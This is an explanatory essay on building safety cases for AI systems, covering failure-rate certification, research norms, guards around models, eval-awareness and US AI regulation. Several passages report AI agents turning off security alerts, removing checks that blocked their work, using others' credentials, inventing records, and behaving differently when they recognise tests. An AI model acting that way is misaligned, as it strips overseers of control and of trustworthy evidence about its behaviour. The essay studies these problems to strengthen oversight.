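A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but can be relied on not to. This is the hardest of the three arguments to support, because the model's behaviour in tests has to be a good guide to how it would behave with a real opportunity to cause harm. But once a model becomes capable of a harm, developers can no longer argue that it is incapable, so they will have to argue either that it is trustworthy or that safeguards would stop it.

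### Seven parts of an argument about cyberattacks

Barrett and colleagues studied an inability argument whose main claim is that releasing a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests on two others, that the model would not make attackers better at familiar kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore relies on the claim that the developer, by monitoring the model after release, would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. If any doubt about the monitoring remains, someone needs to estimate the risk, but they would have to foresee the attacks to do so. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which means arguing that people could withstand an attack the developer failed to foresee.

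They also calculated how much confidence this part of the argument could give. It has seven components, and to be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be very hard to reach when the components include judgements about the future. A complete safety case is also much larger, so if the doubts are independent, they would add up further, as they did with the 100 premises.

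A developer can strengthen her case by supporting the same claim in different ways, as the lift's engineer did with tests and static analysis. For example, she could argue both that the model cannot help attackers and that safeguards would stop it from helping them. But the doubts about these two arguments probably aren't independent, since a developer who underestimates her model is likely to build safeguards that are too weak.

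Barrett and colleagues used language models instead of a panel of human experts to assign probabilities to possible objections. Other people can repeat this procedure and check its reasoning, which they often cannot do with an expert's hunch, but the procedure can still produce the same wrong number each time.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl complain that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe but do not say how much risk is acceptable. They propose that a regulator first choose a maximum probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. Testers would then check whether the system stays within that limit, without needing to know how it works inside.

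Suppose the system is a neural network that recognises pedestrians for a car's automatic brakes. Testers take a photograph in which it has correctly found a pedestrian and make many copies with random disturbances, such as glare. For each copy, they record the network's confidence in the wrong answer it scores highest. If these confidence scores follow a bell curve, the testers can calculate how often a disturbance would push the score over the threshold for an error. They repeat this for many photographs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

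The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about averages. To be 99 percent confident that the true average is no more than t above the measured one, the testers need

n = ln 100 ÷ (2t²)

photographs. If the limit is an error rate of 1 percent and they measure 0.4 percent, they can allow a margin of 0.6 percent. With t = 0.006, they need about 64,000 photographs, which is a practical number.

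In their braking example, however, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one in a billion. Even if the measured error rate were zero, t would have to be 10⁻⁹, and the testers would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. At a billion photographs a second, that would take 73 years. Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative for rare events. If the testers simply counted errors, about 4.6 billion independent tests without an error would be enough. A computer that ran 1,000 tests a second could finish them in about 53 days, but the testers would have to find billions of independent, realistic test scenes. Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for the braking system.

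A threshold six standard deviations above the average gives an error rate of about one in a billion only if the scores still follow the bell curve that far out, and a few thousand disturbed copies cannot show whether they do. In an earlier experiment on small collision-avoidance networks, the method's estimates came within 1 percent of the exact answers, which is accurate enough to check a limit of 5 percent but is no evidence about a limit of one in a billion. When the disturbances are typing errors in a prompt for a language model, the scores often do not fit the curve at all, and the formal guarantee no longer holds.

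The method also starts only from photographs that the network already classifies correctly. If the network always missed pedestrians in dark clothing, the testers would leave out those photographs and the measured failure rate would not rise. The certificate therefore covers how reliably correct answers stay correct under certain disturbances, and the car's maker would need other evidence that the brakes are safe.

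The best part of the proposal is that a regulator has to state the acceptable risk in public before anyone sees the results. A developer then cannot choose a limit to fit its product, and anyone can repeat the test against the same limit.

### Auditing claims instead of certifying systems

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats a numerical limit like aviation's as only an analogy for AI. Engineers can work with such a limit because they have accident records, well-defined failures and systems that change slowly, and Navaie thinks research on advanced AI lacks all three. The principle that worse possible failures call for stronger evidence should still carry over from aviation.

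Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research. For example, researchers should publish their methods and data where it is safe to do so, report unsuccessful results, and have at least one independent team try to overturn any major safety claim. Reviewers can score a paper from zero to two on each principle. The code "does not certify that any AI system is safe", because no set of tests could cover every way people can use a general-purpose model. Navaie compares the code to the rules for clinical trials, which make claims about medicines more reliable even though no trial includes every kind of patient.

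In a pilot study, Navaie looked for good practice in ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Nine discussed the limits of their results, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. None cited an independent replication, audit or attempt to refute its main claim. With only ten papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that cite such checks runs from 0 to 27.8 percent. Navaie judged all the papers alone, so the pilot also lacks the independent check that the code requires. A larger study with a second judge is under way.

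The code would help a hospital manager find out whether others have been able to check the evidence for a model, but not whether the model is safe enough to use, because a well-documented study can show that a model makes too many mistakes.

Outside checks of frontier models are becoming more common. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Aviation has the opposite problem. Many of the people who check an aircraft for the FAA work for its manufacturer, so they know the aircraft well but are not independent.

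### Guards around an AI system

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to avoid relying on the model where they can. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they propose treating AI components as untrusted and surrounding them with simpler ones that engineers can understand and check. The hospital could put a small conventional program between the model and the pump to block any dose above the maximum for that drug.

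If the model orders a dangerous overdose once in 1,000 times, and the program independently fails to block one overdose in 100,000, then an overdose reaches a patient once in 100 million orders:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸

Engineers can specify the program exactly, test it and perhaps prove it correct, so they need only a rough estimate of how often the model goes wrong. But the program protects patients only from the danger its designers had in mind, so it would not stop the model from choosing the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

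A guard may also need AI. A program that stops a driverless car before it hits someone has to detect the person, and engineers usually need machine learning for that. The car's main system and its guard might then both miss the same pedestrian in fog, much as programs written by different students failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Guards are harder still to design for general-purpose agents. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that for many of these agents' tasks, it is difficult to specify a correct result or check for one. An agent can also cause harm by doing a task correctly, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For some tasks, an ordinary program can reliably check the AI's work, as a proof checker does, but for many others the checker would have to be another AI model.

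An agent with access to a computer may also be able to interfere with its guard. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent turned off security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, to cover the alerts as well. A pump's motor cannot switch off its own alarm. Engineers therefore have to prevent the agent from interfering with the guard before they can multiply the agent's failure rate by the guard's.

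Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call the alignment of opaque AI models an "intractable problem". They argue that training can never remove all of a language model's defects, because there are huge numbers of them and each is rare. This is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but training can still make a guarded system safer. If better training made the model's overdoses ten times rarer, the same guard would let through a tenth as many.

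### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a well-behaved model passes a safety test 95 percent of the time and a badly behaved one passes 5 percent of the time. By Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, a pass has a weight of 0.9, which makes it strong evidence. Now suppose the badly behaved model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 81 percent of the time, and the weight of a pass falls to

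(0.95 − 0.81) ÷ (0.95 + 0.81) ≈ 0.08

More tests would help if the model recognised each one independently of the others, since it would then have about an 88 percent chance of failing at least one of ten tests. But if the same clue revealed that all ten were tests, the model could pass them all.

Models often recognise tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a coding agent respected warnings it came across during its work. Infobae reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, depending on the model, but in only 5 to 23 percent of the real cases.

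Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had apparently misidentified its purpose. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the test as one about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose made a large difference.

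So a model that recognises a test can look either more or less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen could only approximately match the test with real cases, and six models are too few to show which error is more common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that either error can occur. The company also finds that newer models are better at detecting unrealistic details, so a test that is realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

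### A defeater that developers have to answer

A language model's ability to recognize tests is a defeater, like the discovery that a lift's checking program mistakes open doors for closed ones. It undermines the evidence from the affected tests without showing that the model is unsafe or that no better evidence is possible. The lift's engineers would repair the checking program, and AI developers can likewise look for evidence that does not depend on fooling the model.

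One way to find it is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and use, and runs auditing agents that search for bad behaviour. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and inventing records. A model's ability to recognise some tests evidently does not hide all of its failures.

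This reply leaves the burden on the developer. A belief in safety that rested on the affected tests is no longer justified until she answers the defeater, and an answer for one model may not hold for its successor. Monitoring may also become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tracked the properties that let people catch models misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected.

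Logs of real use can show how an agent responds to everyday warnings, but not what it would do in a situation that has never arisen, such as having control of a power grid. This was the strongest of Arvan's objections. When an agent could cause harm as great as a power grid failure, a developer would need a good theory of why the model behaves as it does, or safeguards that would work even if it behaved badly.

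### What regulators require

Aviation regulators have started by restoring some of the grounds for reliance that machine learning lacks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the same year covers models that assist or work alongside people, but not those that keep learning in service. Levy and Perl describe a European working group on certifying neural networks for safety-critical uses in aircraft. Researchers have proved exact safety properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but such proofs quickly become impractical as networks grow.

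American states regulate frontier AI developers mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. No other state had required them, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

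None of these laws requires an official to find that a frontier model is safe before its developer releases it. Incident reports could still help developers and regulators learn from failures, as they have in aviation, but an airliner's manufacturer must also persuade a regulator that the design is safe before the plane carries passengers.
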